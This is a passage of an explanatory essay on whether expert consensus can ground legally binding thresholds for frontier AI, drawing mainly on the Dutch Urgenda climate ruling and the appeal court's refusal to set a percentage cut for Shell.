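# Whether expert consensus can ground legally binding thresholds for frontier AI

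## What does it mean for expert consensus to ground a legal threshold?

Legislatures, regulators and occasionally courts turn scientific findings into numbers with legal force, such as the amount of lead permitted in drinking water or the radiation dose a worker may receive in a year. In a much-discussed climate case, *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order that the Dutch state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The figure came from a range of 25 to 40 per cent in a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

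Artificial intelligence has no equivalent figure. One stated goal of the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in 2024, was to define the point at which the risks of the most advanced AI would be severe without safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had yet published a single authoritative and accepted set of thresholds for that point. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) observed that AI companies still define their own risk thresholds, without external verification.

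Whether judges or lawmakers could do for AI what the Dutch courts did for emissions depends on what climate scientists contributed to the Dutch result. They contributed less than one might think.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set of frontier models changes. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, named Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and o3 among the frontier models of March 2025, and none of them would make the list now. A law about frontier AI therefore needs a test for which models it covers, and the test usually includes a threshold, a stated value at which a legal consequence begins. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary tools, and advise lawmakers to plan for changing what a threshold measures as well as its value.

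A compute threshold is stated in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawyers and engineers write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A capability threshold is stated as something a model can do, such as giving substantial help in making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is stated as a probability and severity of harm.

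Only a risk threshold refers to harm directly. Compute and capability are measurable proxies that the law uses for harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as the usual way for AI developers to express how much risk they accept, but developers disagree on where to set them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found the published versions so different that outsiders have trouble comparing them or verifying that a model has crossed one.

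The law can also regulate without setting a number. A duty of care requires people to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others, and courts often decide case by case what is reasonable. Colorado, for example, enacted a statute that places this duty on developers and deployers of AI systems. A consensus range, which is a span of values that an expert body endorses without choosing one, falls between an open-ended duty and a fixed number. The IPCC's 25 to 40 per cent was such a range, and someone other than the IPCC had to choose 25 per cent from it.

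### Triggers and limits

A trigger is a threshold above which extra duties apply but the activity stays lawful. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, contained one. Developers had to report safety test results to the government for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*).

A limit is a threshold that nobody may cross, or that may be crossed only with permission. The Dutch order set a limit, since cutting emissions by at least 25 per cent from the 1990 level means keeping them at or below 75 per cent of that level.

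*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises a version of OpenAI's voluntary safety framework that contains both a trigger and a limit. A model with "High" capabilities requires additional safeguards, which makes that rating a trigger. A "Critical" rating is a limit, although a self-imposed one, because it requires the company to halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

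A lawmaker needs more expert agreement to set a limit than to set a reporting trigger. A reporting trigger set too low makes some developers of harmless models file reports, but a limit set too low stops useful, harmless work, and the people it stops will want to know why that number was chosen. Evidence that easily supports a duty to report at 10^26 operations might be far too weak to support a ban at the same threshold.

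### What consensus might supply

People who say that a legal threshold rests on expert consensus may mean three different things: that experts proved a danger exists, that they supplied the number for the threshold, or that their agreement gave someone the authority to impose it.

In the Dutch case, the state accepted the climate science, so the parties agreed on the danger. The number came from the IPCC's range, but its legal authority came from the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Dutch constitution requires Dutch courts to apply. The IPCC claims no such authority and describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The United Nations panel on AI has adopted the same formula, and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations either. Such scientific bodies deliberately decline to act as lawmakers, partly because governments would otherwise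 be slower to trust them on the facts.

Experts can also agree that a danger exists without setting a numerical threshold. The United Nations panel's members write that no scientific guarantee exists that AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) will obey their instructions, but no threshold follows from that finding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is even further from providing a threshold, since it records agreement on which research to do next.

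The number is never purely a matter of fact, though it looks more like one than the other contributions do. Suppose engineers agreed that a stretch of road would have one death a decade if traffic moved at 30 kilometres an hour, three at 50 and ten at 70, and also agreed on how many hours drivers would lose at each lower speed. These figures would not determine the right speed limit, however precise further research made them. A council that chose 50 over 30 would be deciding that the time saved justified two more deaths a decade. Another council could choose 30 from the same figures without making a scientific mistake.

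Regulators of dangerous industries make this choice openly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year counts as "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as "broadly acceptable". Engineers can estimate where a given reactor falls, but setting these limits, and leaving the risks between them open to argument, means deciding how much risk people should have to accept.

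Frontier AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before it releases a model. Some researchers want the public to have a say, for instance through panels of different affected groups. That proposal makes sense only if technical experts cannot settle the question alone.

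### Scientific and normative consensus

Scientific consensus is general agreement among experts in a field about a matter of fact, based on accumulated evidence. Normative consensus is wide agreement among states or institutions about what should be done. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

The factual claim behind the IPCC range was conditional. If the world was to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 2°C, developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. Climate scientists can establish a claim of that kind. Whether 2°C is the right limit depends partly on how much damage is tolerable, and states settled that question over years of climate conferences, later moving towards 1.5°C.

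The Dutch judges relied on both agreement among experts and agreement among states. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a court interpreting the Convention must take scientific insights into account. It may also use the common ground method, which interprets a human right in light of widely shared international views, including those in texts that do not bind the state in question. Without such agreement among states, even excellent expert evidence would have given the judges much less to rely on.

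Scientists sometimes agree on what ought to be done, which differs from both kinds of consensus described above. In October 2026 about 400 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. The letter would give a judge little evidence of either scientific consensus or consensus among states, because it is a recommendation and its signatories are not states.

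Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify postponing protective measures. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands reasoned in line with this principle when it held that a state's duty to prevent harm can apply even if it is uncertain that the danger will materialise. The principle bears on AI because, as the United Nations panel's members warn, conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be of use. But it does not determine whether a threshold should be set at 10^25 operations or 10^27.

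### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The IPCC's findings carry unusual weight in court, in large part because of the procedure behind them. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a supervising bureau selects authors from the nominees for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions. The authors divide into working groups on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and the ways of limiting it. Instead of voting, they meet repeatedly and argue until they agree on a wording, or else they record the disagreement.

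Their drafts then go through several rounds of review. Any interested expert may comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment on the second, which comes with a draft Summary for Policymakers, and governments comment once more on the final version of the summary. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments for its Sixth Assessment Report. The authors must address every comment, and the IPCC later publishes their replies to those on the first two drafts.

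IPCC authors also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. *Understanding the IPCC* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian climate research organisation Ouranos, describes its two scales. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the amount of evidence and how far it agrees. The likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Anyone who wants to turn a finding into a rule can therefore see how certain the authors are of it.

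Finally, governments endorse the result. They approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists, but they only "accept" the full report, meaning they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced (IPCC, 2024). This difference matters legally because a government would find it hard to dispute in court a summary sentence it had approved, but it has never negotiated the sentences in the chapters.

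Government involvement can keep topics out of an expert consensus. The scholarly chapter *Governmental approval* describes states opposing references to "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers wanted attention elsewhere. The scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence, but they can't use that veto to restore a topic that governments have kept out.

A more worrying criticism for AI is that seeking agreement favours quantified, expected outcomes and plays down extreme possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges this and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If the same thing happened with AI, an IPCC for AI would probably agree on figures for the milder harms first. Bommasani was writing before the United Nations set up its AI panel, and knew of no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy. The panel's 40 members have full discretion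 over what they publish, so their report is independent of governments, but governments do not approve it line by line as they do an IPCC summary.

### From expert opinion to binding rule

Expert opinion can become binding through a court, a statute, or an agency acting under a statute. A court applies existing law, such as a human right or a duty of care, to the dispute before it. Judges have no mandate to decide how much risk a society should accept, so they need a number with strong backing from outside the court. The Dutch courts respected this limit by ordering only the smallest emissions cut in the IPCC's range and leaving the state to choose its own measures.

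A legislature does not need expert consensus to set a legal threshold. Deciding which risks people must bear is part of its job, and it can write a number into a statute while experts still disagree, though it may choose badly.

An agency gets its authority from the legislature and usually has to determine the threshold itself. It can choose a figure that no scientific body has endorsed if it stays within its statutory powers and can defend the choice on the evidence when someone challenges it.

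## How did Dutch courts turn a range of 25 to 40 per cent into a binding duty?

The figure in the Dutch order comes from a table in the IPCC's *Implications of regime stringency* (2007), a section of its Fourth Assessment Report. The table lists how far emissions would have to fall for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to level off at three different concentrations. For the lowest, 450 parts per million (ppm), developed countries as a group would have to emit 25 to 40 per cent less in 2020 than in 1990. The range is 10 to 30 per cent for 550 ppm and 0 to 25 per cent for 650 ppm. The 25 to 40 per cent range therefore assumes the most ambitious of the three targets. The Hague Court of Appeal (2018), the second of three courts to hear the case, noted that even 450 ppm gave only a better than even chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

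The figures in the row were based on the assumption that emissions in Latin America, the Middle East and much of Asia would also fall well below their expected path. According to a note, the ranges did not imply political feasibility. Readers were also warned that the percentages for individual countries might lie outside the range, which became important once a single country was in court.

### The studies behind the range

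Den Elzen and Höhne (2008), in *Reductions of greenhouse gas emissions in Annex I and non-Annex I countries*, explained how they had compiled the table for the IPCC. ("Annex I" is the UN climate convention's name for the developed countries.) The IPCC cited sixteen studies. A typical study sets a ceiling on world emissions in 2020 and divides it among countries by a formula. One formula moves every country towards equal emissions per person, another bases cuts on each country's contribution to warming, and another bases them on income. Den Elzen and Höhne did not judge between the formulas. Part of the gap between 25 and 40 per cent therefore reflects a disagreement about fairness, which further climate research would not resolve.

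The evidence for the 450 ppm row was thinner than the number sixteen suggests. Researchers had studied 550 ppm more, and most had counted only carbon dioxide. When the IPCC was writing, just two published studies covered all greenhouse gases at the lowest level, one by den Elzen's group and one by Höhne's, with about four more in press. The two groups also assumed different levels of world emissions in 2020. Höhne's group assumed 10 per cent above the 1990 level, and so arrived at steeper cuts for developed countries. Den Elzen's assumed 25 per cent above, which makes the cuts before 2020 easier and the later ones harder. When the IPCC combined the results, it left out outliers and gave more weight to recent studies that covered all the gases.

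None of this makes the range wrong. Den Elzen and Höhne compared it with studies published after the IPCC report and found no reason to change it. But the range summarised a small modelling literature, much of which its compilers had written themselves.

### How governments took up the number

In August 2007 a working group under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for developed countries, "recognised" the range. Den Elzen and Höhne write that the group could agree on this because recognising the range was not a decision to adopt it, and because the United States, which had not ratified the protocol, took no part. Four months later in Bali, where the United States did take part, the European Union proposed the same wording, but it was not adopted. The final text called for "deep cuts in global emissions" and cited the IPCC report only in a footnote.

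The Supreme Court of the Netherlands began its list of international support with Bali and then traced the number through later conferences, where the wording became firmer. At Cancún in 2010, the Kyoto countries noted that reaching the IPCC's lowest concentrations would require developed countries as a group to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent, and urged them to raise their targets. In Durban a year later, they wrote "at least 25–40 per cent", adding the words "at least", which are not in the IPCC table. The Doha conference of 2012 called on developed countries to aim for the same cuts, and the conferences in Warsaw, Lima and Paris repeated this by referring to earlier texts. The percentage no longer appeared after 2015. Decisions of these conferences are generally not legally binding, which probably made the number easier to repeat.

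The EU told the other parties that developed countries together should cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent, and its institutions described a 30 per cent cut as scientifically necessary. But the EU itself promised only 20 per cent by 2020, or 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable commitments, which they did not.

The Netherlands adopted a 30 per cent target in 2007. In October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that developed countries' offers fell short of the 25 to 40 per cent needed "to stay on a credible track" towards 2°C. After 2011 the government replaced the 30 per cent target with its share of the EU's 20 per cent target. Langemeijer and Wissink (2019), the two law officers who advised the Supreme Court on the case, record that the state said it had reacted to the financial crisis and used the latitude that EU rules gave it. The state never offered a reason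 based on climate science.

### From negligence to human rights

Urgenda, a foundation that campaigns for a faster transition to a sustainable society, asked for an order requiring the Dutch state to cut emissions by 40 per cent, or at least by 25 per cent. In June 2015, the District Court in The Hague ordered the 25 per cent cut. It relied on the state's duty of care under Dutch civil law, which it interpreted partly using a 1965 precedent on hazardous negligence. The court thought Urgenda could not invoke the European Convention on Human Rights directly, because Urgenda was not itself a victim of a violation.

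The Hague Court of Appeal upheld the order in October 2018 on a different basis. It held that the victim rule decides only who may complain to the European Court of Human Rights, whereas Dutch law lets an interest group sue on behalf of residents. Urgenda could therefore rely on Article 2 of the Convention, which protects life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life. The Supreme Court confirmed the result on 20 December 2019.

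The facts were settled by the time the case reached the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, which checks whether lower judges applied the law correctly and gave comprehensible reasons but does not hear the evidence again. The state had also accepted the climate science and agreed that the Netherlands had to help limit warming. On appeal it stressed the uncertainties in the science, but it mainly disagreed with Urgenda about timing. It wanted to cut emissions less before 2020 and faster afterwards.

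The judges reworded the science, and the state complained. Two advisers, Langemeijer and Wissink, compared the texts. The IPCC had written that a further rise of 1 to 2°C posed significant risks to "many unique and threatened systems", including biodiversity hotspots. In the District Court's summary, the IPCC had established that 2°C of warming creates a risk of dangerous, irreversible climate change. The appeal judges wrote that concentrations "may not" exceed 450 ppm, where the IPCC had described which concentration went with which temperature. Langemeijer and Wissink defended such phrases as shorthand for readers of the judgment. That seems fair for the 450 ppm wording and a little generous for the District Court's summary, though the summary's wording mattered little once the state had conceded the danger.

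### A duty to do its part

Under Strasbourg case law, Articles 2 and 8 oblige a state to act when it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people in its territory. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands explained that a risk is "immediate" if it threatens people directly, even if the harm may be decades away. The duty protects whole populations as well as identifiable individuals, but it must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the state. The state has no discretion over whether to act on such a risk, but it may choose its measures, provided they are reasonable and suitable.

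This duty is awkward to apply to climate change, because no state can stop climate change alone. The Netherlands produced about 0.35 per cent of world emissions in 2014. Langemeijer and Wissink assumed that the extra Dutch cuts would lower warming in 2100 by 0.000045°C, an amount too small to measure.

The justices answered that a state is responsible for its own part. The UN climate convention obliges every party to take measures, international law forbids states to cause one another harm, and many legal systems hold a polluter liable for its share of damage that several polluters caused. If a small share were an excuse, a country could always avoid responsibility by pointing to the others. The justices also reasoned that the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming passes 2°C, so every tonne that a country avoids leaves more room, and "no reduction is negligible".

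### When judges may name a figure

A state's duty to do its part does not specify how much it must cut emissions. In paragraphs 6.2 to 6.6, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands explained how a court may determine a figure. It first conceded that the question is in principle political, since states have to negotiate their shares among themselves and, within the Netherlands, government and parliament decide. Courts can still check whether the state has fallen below the lower limit of its share, as it clearly would if it did nothing.

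To set the limit above zero, judges need material from outside the court. The justices held that a court can establish a state's "minimum fair share" from views, agreements or consensus among states and international organisations if these are clear enough. The shared view must have wide support and draw on climate science. Where such a view exists, courts must use it.

The justices relied on the common ground method, and in particular on *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008), to use non-binding texts as evidence of this view. In that case, the Strasbourg judges held that a state need not have ratified every relevant international instrument, as long as the instruments show norms developing in one direction and common ground in modern societies.

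The judges also drew on two other parts of the Convention case law. Article 13 guarantees an effective remedy, so a court must at least look for objective grounds from which it can derive a concrete standard. States also owe due diligence, and may have to show that their policy keeps them above the minimum. Under paragraph 6.6, however, judges must show restraint, especially when the rules or agreements are not themselves binding, and may derive an obligation in this way only in clear-cut cases.

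### Applying the test to the range

Nearly all the evidence of consensus came from governments. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands reviewed the conference resolutions and the EU's statements and found "a high degree of international consensus" that developed countries urgently needed to cut emissions by at least 25 to 40 per cent. This consensus was the common ground the court used to interpret the Convention. The justices also cited agreement in climate science, but a modelling result became a standard for interpretation because states had kept repeating it.

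The state replied that the science had changed. The IPCC's next report, of 2013 and 2014, described several routes to 2°C and contained no percentages for 2020. The Hague Court of Appeal found the missing percentages unremarkable, since the IPCC was by then concentrating on 2030. It also noted that in 87 per cent of the scenarios, the modellers had assumed that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air. Nobody had shown that the technologies for this worked at scale, and the European Academies Science Advisory Council had concluded that they had "only limited realistic potential". The Supreme Court agreed that the state could not base its policy on these scenarios without taking irresponsible risks, which would conflict with the precautionary principle. The principle therefore limited which scientific scenarios the state could rely on.

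The courts also had to apply the range to one country, although it described developed countries as a group. The Supreme Court reasoned that the climate convention makes each state individually responsible, so the group's range applies in principle to each member. Developed countries could have agreed to share the work unequally, but the state did not claim that they had done so for this target, and it had once read the range as applying to itself. The Court of Appeal had noted that the Netherlands was among the richest developed countries per head and that the EU had assigned it one of the higher national targets, which suggested, if anything, an above-average Dutch share.

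That is a reasonable inference, but it depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The IPCC authors had said that individual countries might fall outside the range, and Langemeijer and Wissink conceded that other formulas for sharing the cuts were conceivable. In their view, the state had to show why the Netherlands should do less than the group, and it had not tried. They also cautioned against simply generalising the ruling on Dutch emissions to other countries. In *The State of the Netherlands v. Urgenda foundation*, Mayer (2019) asked how a court can determine a target for a country with such a tiny share of world emissions. He found the lower courts' answers inspiring but "perhaps not entirely convincing".

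The change of target after 2011 also seriously weakened the state's case. The state claimed that faster cuts after 2020 would make up for slower ones before, while admitting that delay makes later cuts larger and more expensive. Its own planning counted against this claim. It had set a target of 49 per cent for 2030 by drawing a straight line to 95 per cent in 2050, and when the appeal judges asked, it confirmed that the same line gave 28 per cent for 2020. It said only that there "are certainly possibilities" for measures to make up for the delay.

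The Supreme Court of the Netherlands concluded that the state had to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent because it had not justified doing less. The consensus was in effect a default, and a state with a worked-out alternative might have been allowed to depart from it. It is hard to say how the case would have ended if the Netherlands had produced one.

### Why 25 per cent

Nobody in the case had to show that 25 per cent was the right amount. The District Court ordered no more than that because it thought the state's discretion ruled out a larger cut. Urgenda did not appeal on that point, so The Hague Court of Appeal could not have ordered more. The Supreme Court then found a principled reason for the same figure in the minimum fair share test.

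A judge can defend the bottom of the range, 25 per cent, by saying that anyone who accepts the range accepts at least that much. Picking 33 per cent would have meant explaining why one formula for sharing the burden was fairer than another, since rival formulas accounted for part of the range's width. The 25 per cent figure was also below the old Dutch target of 30 per cent, the 28 per cent on the state's own line, and the 26 to 27 per cent that forecasters expected the EU as a whole to reach.

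The justices observed that 2°C and the matching concentrations were estimates, that dangerous change might arrive sooner, and that precaution therefore called for larger cuts. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning leads towards 40 per cent, but the courts used it only to reject cuts below the range, not to require more than the minimum of 25 per cent. They enforced that minimum strictly. Forecasters at the time of the appeal expected a Dutch cut of 23 per cent, with a margin from 19 to 27, and the appeal judges called that margin unacceptable because it left a real chance of missing the target.

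### Objections to the order

The state argued that elected politicians should set the pace of emissions cuts because the choice means weighing the interests of industry, energy supply, health care, education and defence. In section 8, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands agreed that government and parliament have wide discretion, but said that judges decide whether that discretion has been used within the law, which in the Netherlands includes the Convention. Dutch precedent forbids judges to order the legislature to pass a statute with particular content. The order did not break this rule because it set a result and left the choice of measures open, even though many of the possible measures would require legislation.

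This reply is more convincing about how the state cuts emissions than about how far and how fast it must cut them. The state could still choose between measures such as closing coal plants and taxing fuel. But it had also wanted to choose the speed of the cuts, and the order set a minimum for that. The justices could defend this minimum only because they thought that governments, including the Dutch one, already agreed on how far emissions had to fall by 2020.

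Governments might well object that they never agreed to be bound by the range. They had kept the conference decisions non-binding, partly for reasons of negotiating strategy, as the justices acknowledged. The state's lawyers therefore argued that its human rights duties should follow the agreements that did bind it, chiefly the EU's 20 per cent target. Langemeijer and Wissink answered that the common ground method lets judges look beyond binding texts, and that the EU measures left member states free to do more. This answer is solid as Convention law, but it may give governments reason to be more careful with conference resolutions once they have seen one help to create an enforceable limit.

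Another weakness is that the range rested on few studies. The Hague Court of Appeal held that repetition at successive conferences "confirms the fact" that developed countries needed to cut by at least 25 to 40 per cent. This is weak confirmation, because the resolutions all drew on the same 2007 report and the later ones added no new evidence about the climate. The Supreme Court's use of the resolutions as common ground is sounder, because they are good evidence of what states have agreed to say. The better defence of the number itself is that den Elzen and Höhne had checked it against newer studies, and that the state never presented a scenario in which a smaller cut by 2020 would be enough.

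### After the judgment

International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, a case summary from an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that the Netherlands met the target, with emissions at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Emissions exceeded that limit again in later years, partly because activity recovered after the Covid-19 lockdowns. The order set no percentage for those years, and International IDEA lists the judgment as implemented. In December 2019, Parliament also passed a law to phase out coal power, although the government had announced that plan before the appeal judges ruled.

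It is difficult to establish how much the order itself reduced emissions, partly because the measurements changed. Before the District Court, the state had expected emissions in 2020 to be 14 to 17 per cent below the 1990 level. By the time of the appeal, the forecast was 23 per cent. The Hague Court of Appeal explained that most of the difference came from a new calculation method that raised the estimate for 1990, so the state had moved closer to compliance largely without emitting less. The Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands pointed out that total emissions since 1990 were much higher than it had thought, which made the forecast of 23 per cent worse for the climate than the earlier one of 17.

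## Why did an appeal court refuse to set a percentage for Shell?

After *Urgenda*, Dutch judges had to decide whether similar reasoning applied to a company. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, had sued the oil and gas company Shell in 2019. In May 2021, the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its worldwide emissions by a net 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. On 12 November 2024, The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) quashed that order.

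The appeal judges agreed with Milieudefensie that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions, and they accepted a broad consensus that the world must emit 45 per cent less by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. But they could not find a percentage that applied to Shell, whether 45 or any other.

### What Milieudefensie asked for

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from their own installations, and scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam and heat they buy. Scope 3 covers everything else in the value chain, including what customers emit when they burn the company's fuel. About 95 per cent of Shell's emissions are in scope 3. In *Notes of the Oral Arguments*, Milieudefensie's lawyers, Fruytier and Cox (2026), said that Shell emits more than any country except China, the United States, India and Russia.

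The 2021 order included scope 3, according to Manifest's investor briefing *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment* (2026). The order left Shell free to choose how to make the cut, which caused Milieudefensie trouble on appeal. In the appeal, Milieudefensie defended the 45 per cent and asked for 35 or 25 per cent if the judges would not order that much. The lower figures came from scenarios by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, in which warming stays below 2°C.

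The 45 per cent figure came from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. In the pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. The middle half of those pathways have cuts of between 40 and 60 per cent. The IPCC's 2022 report put the 2030 cut at 48 per cent from 2019 levels, with a range of 36 to 69 per cent. Milieudefensie was therefore asking for roughly the central figure, whereas the courts in *Urgenda* had ordered only the lowest figure in a range.

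At the Glasgow climate conference, governments also recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a global cut of 45 per cent from the 2010 level by 2030. So the judges had evidence of a consensus among both scientists and states, but only about the world as a whole.

### A duty of care without a number

The Hague Court of Appeal interpreted the duty of care in Dutch civil law in light of human rights, which bind states directly but can influence what private parties owe one another. It also used non-binding texts such as the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights. The court concluded that companies must help limit dangerous climate change, and that it could expect more of Shell than of most companies because Shell has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century.

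Shell argued that only a legislature can weigh the interests involved in the energy transition. The judges disagreed. European Union law makes large emitters buy allowances and draw up transition plans, but neither the EU nor the Dutch legislature has provided that a company which follows these rules has no further duty. Shell also denied responsibility for what its customers burn, and lost on that point too. (A Paris court ruled in June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for such emissions, as Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, reports.)

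The appeal judges looked for a number rather than saying that courts must leave numbers to politicians, which affects how far the judgment reaches.

The judges rejected the claim on scopes 1 and 2 because a Dutch court will not order someone to do what they are likely to do anyway. Shell's own target amounted to a 48 per cent cut from 2019 levels by 2030, and it had achieved most of that by the end of 2023. Milieudefensie had not shown that Shell would probably abandon the target. For scope 3, Shell had no overall target for 2030, and no legislation set a percentage for individual companies or for the oil and gas industry, so the judges asked whether climate scientists agreed on one.

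### Why the global average did not fit

A global cut of 45 per cent is an average across all countries and sectors, some of which have to cut more and others less. The judges used an example to explain why this matters for Shell, which sells oil and gas but no coal.

Suppose that a power station emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day by burning another company's coal, and would emit 60 tonnes if it made the same electricity from Shell's gas. If it switches, the world emits 40 tonnes less. Shell's scope 3 emissions rise by 60 tonnes, because they include what its new customer burns, and the coal supplier's fall by 100. An order to cut Shell's total would count the switch against Shell, though the climate is better off. (The tonnages here are invented, but the parties agreed that gas does less harm to the climate than coal.)

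The same problem arises between sectors. In the IEA's 2023 path to net zero, emissions between 2022 and 2030 fall by 20 per cent in industry, around 25 per cent in transport, around 40 per cent in buildings and almost half in electricity. A company that sold fuel only for transport, to customers who followed the path exactly, would record a fall of about 25 per cent, far short of 45 per cent. Transport and buildings account for a significant part of Shell's scope 3 emissions.

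The Hague Court of Appeal therefore held that the average could apply to Shell only if Shell's products and customers resembled those of the world as a whole. Shell had argued, with reasons, that they did not, and Milieudefensie had not disputed this.

The case differs most from *Urgenda* on this point. The figure in *Urgenda* also described a group, but the Dutch state never explained why its share should be smaller, whereas Shell did. Milieudefensie replied that the same percentage for every company was the obvious solution, because nobody had agreed on how to divide the cut among them, and that a large company from the rich world should, if anything, do more. The judges accepted that Shell's size was a reason for it to have a duty, but thought such considerations were too general to derive a figure from.

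The coal example shows that higher gas sales by Shell could lower world emissions, but the judges did not find that Shell's extra gas would replace coal. The example also has little bearing on oil products, which made up 48 per cent of the energy Shell sold in 2023. The judges next considered a narrower standard, for oil and gas alone, which would avoid much of the difficulty.

### The range for oil and gas

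Both sides called experts and cited published scenarios. Milieudefensie converted the figures to a common base year, 2019, and its lawyers showed the result to the Supreme Court again in 2026.

| Scenario | Cut in oil by 2030 | Cut in gas by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| IPCC low-demand scenario | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| IEA net zero scenario, 2023 | 36.2% | 30.1% |
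| Hawkes (Shell's expert), developed countries | 33.2% | 45.1% |
| International Institute for Sustainable Development | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| Hawkes, as recalculated for Milieudefensie | 28.5% | 33.2% |

Shell disputed the conversion, including the new version of its own expert's figures. It also pointed out that the EU's climate package would reduce oil by only 12 per cent and gas by 18 per cent in 2030. At the other extreme, the Tyndall Centre's researchers called for the wealthiest producing countries to cut their output by 74 per cent by 2030, and the poorest by 14 per cent.

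The Hague Court of Appeal could not draw a clear enough conclusion from this material to base an order against one company on it. Some sources measured oil and gas production, and others measured the emissions from burning them. The experts had criticised one another's methods, and even Milieudefensie's conversions left a range of more than 20 percentage points.

The judges also called the figures unstable. In 2021, the IEA's scenario had oil falling by 35 per cent and gas by 18 per cent by 2030, but two years later the figures were 28 and 23 per cent. Part of this change seems to come from the different base year. In the later scenario, oil falls by about 4 per cent a year, or 28 per cent over the eight years from 2022 and 36 per cent over the eleven years from 2019. Measured from 2019, the oil figure therefore hardly changed, but the gas figure rose from 18 to 30 per cent.

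The judges did not adopt the IEA's percentage, although doing so would have let them avoid the disagreement between the parties' experts. They declined because the IEA had never meant its scenario as a binding standard for a company and might revise it again. The IEA had described the scenario as "a path, not the path" to net zero.

Milieudefensie could not use the precautionary principle to establish a percentage either. In the judges' view, the principle lets a court act when the consequences of an activity are uncertain. Here, nobody disputed the consequences of emitting carbon dioxide, but it was uncertain which standard applied to Shell, and the judges would not resolve that uncertainty against a private party.

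### Do the scenarios disagree?

The judges inferred from the spread that experts had "ample differences of opinion" about the percentages and the methods. Fruytier and Cox call this a misreading, and cite a 2026 *Science* article by Dietz and colleagues that makes the same point in response to the judgment. Both argue that the scenarios differ because modellers start from different assumptions, so the spread is not evidence of a scientific dispute.

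Most of the models calculate a cheap way to reach a climate target, so the figure for oil and gas depends on how much the modeller thinks other sources can cut. A rough calculation in the lawyers' notes illustrates this. Oil and gas cause 48 per cent of world carbon dioxide emissions, and other sources cause 52 per cent. If the other sources cut their emissions by 60 per cent, they contribute 31.2 points (0.60 × 52) of the 45-point cut the world needs. Oil and gas must supply the remaining 13.8 points, which is 28.75 per cent of their own emissions.

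A different assumption changes the answer a great deal. If emissions from the other sources fall by only 45 per cent, oil and gas emissions must also fall by 45 per cent. If emissions from the other sources fall by 70 per cent, oil and gas emissions need to fall by only about 18 per cent. Two modellers could reach these different results even if they agreed on everything about the climate.

So the critics seem right about where much of the spread comes from, and the judges' phrase about differences of opinion was at best imprecise. But this may not help Milieudefensie. More research might settle a disagreement about facts, but here somebody has to decide how much to ask of coal users in developing countries, or how far to rely on technologies that may not work at scale. A judge may find that decision even harder to justify than choosing between experts.

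### If Shell stopped selling

Another reason the appeal judges rejected the scope 3 claim was that the claimant lacked a sufficient interest in the order it sought. Under Dutch law, a claim fails on this ground if the order would make no relevant difference to what the claimant wants to protect.

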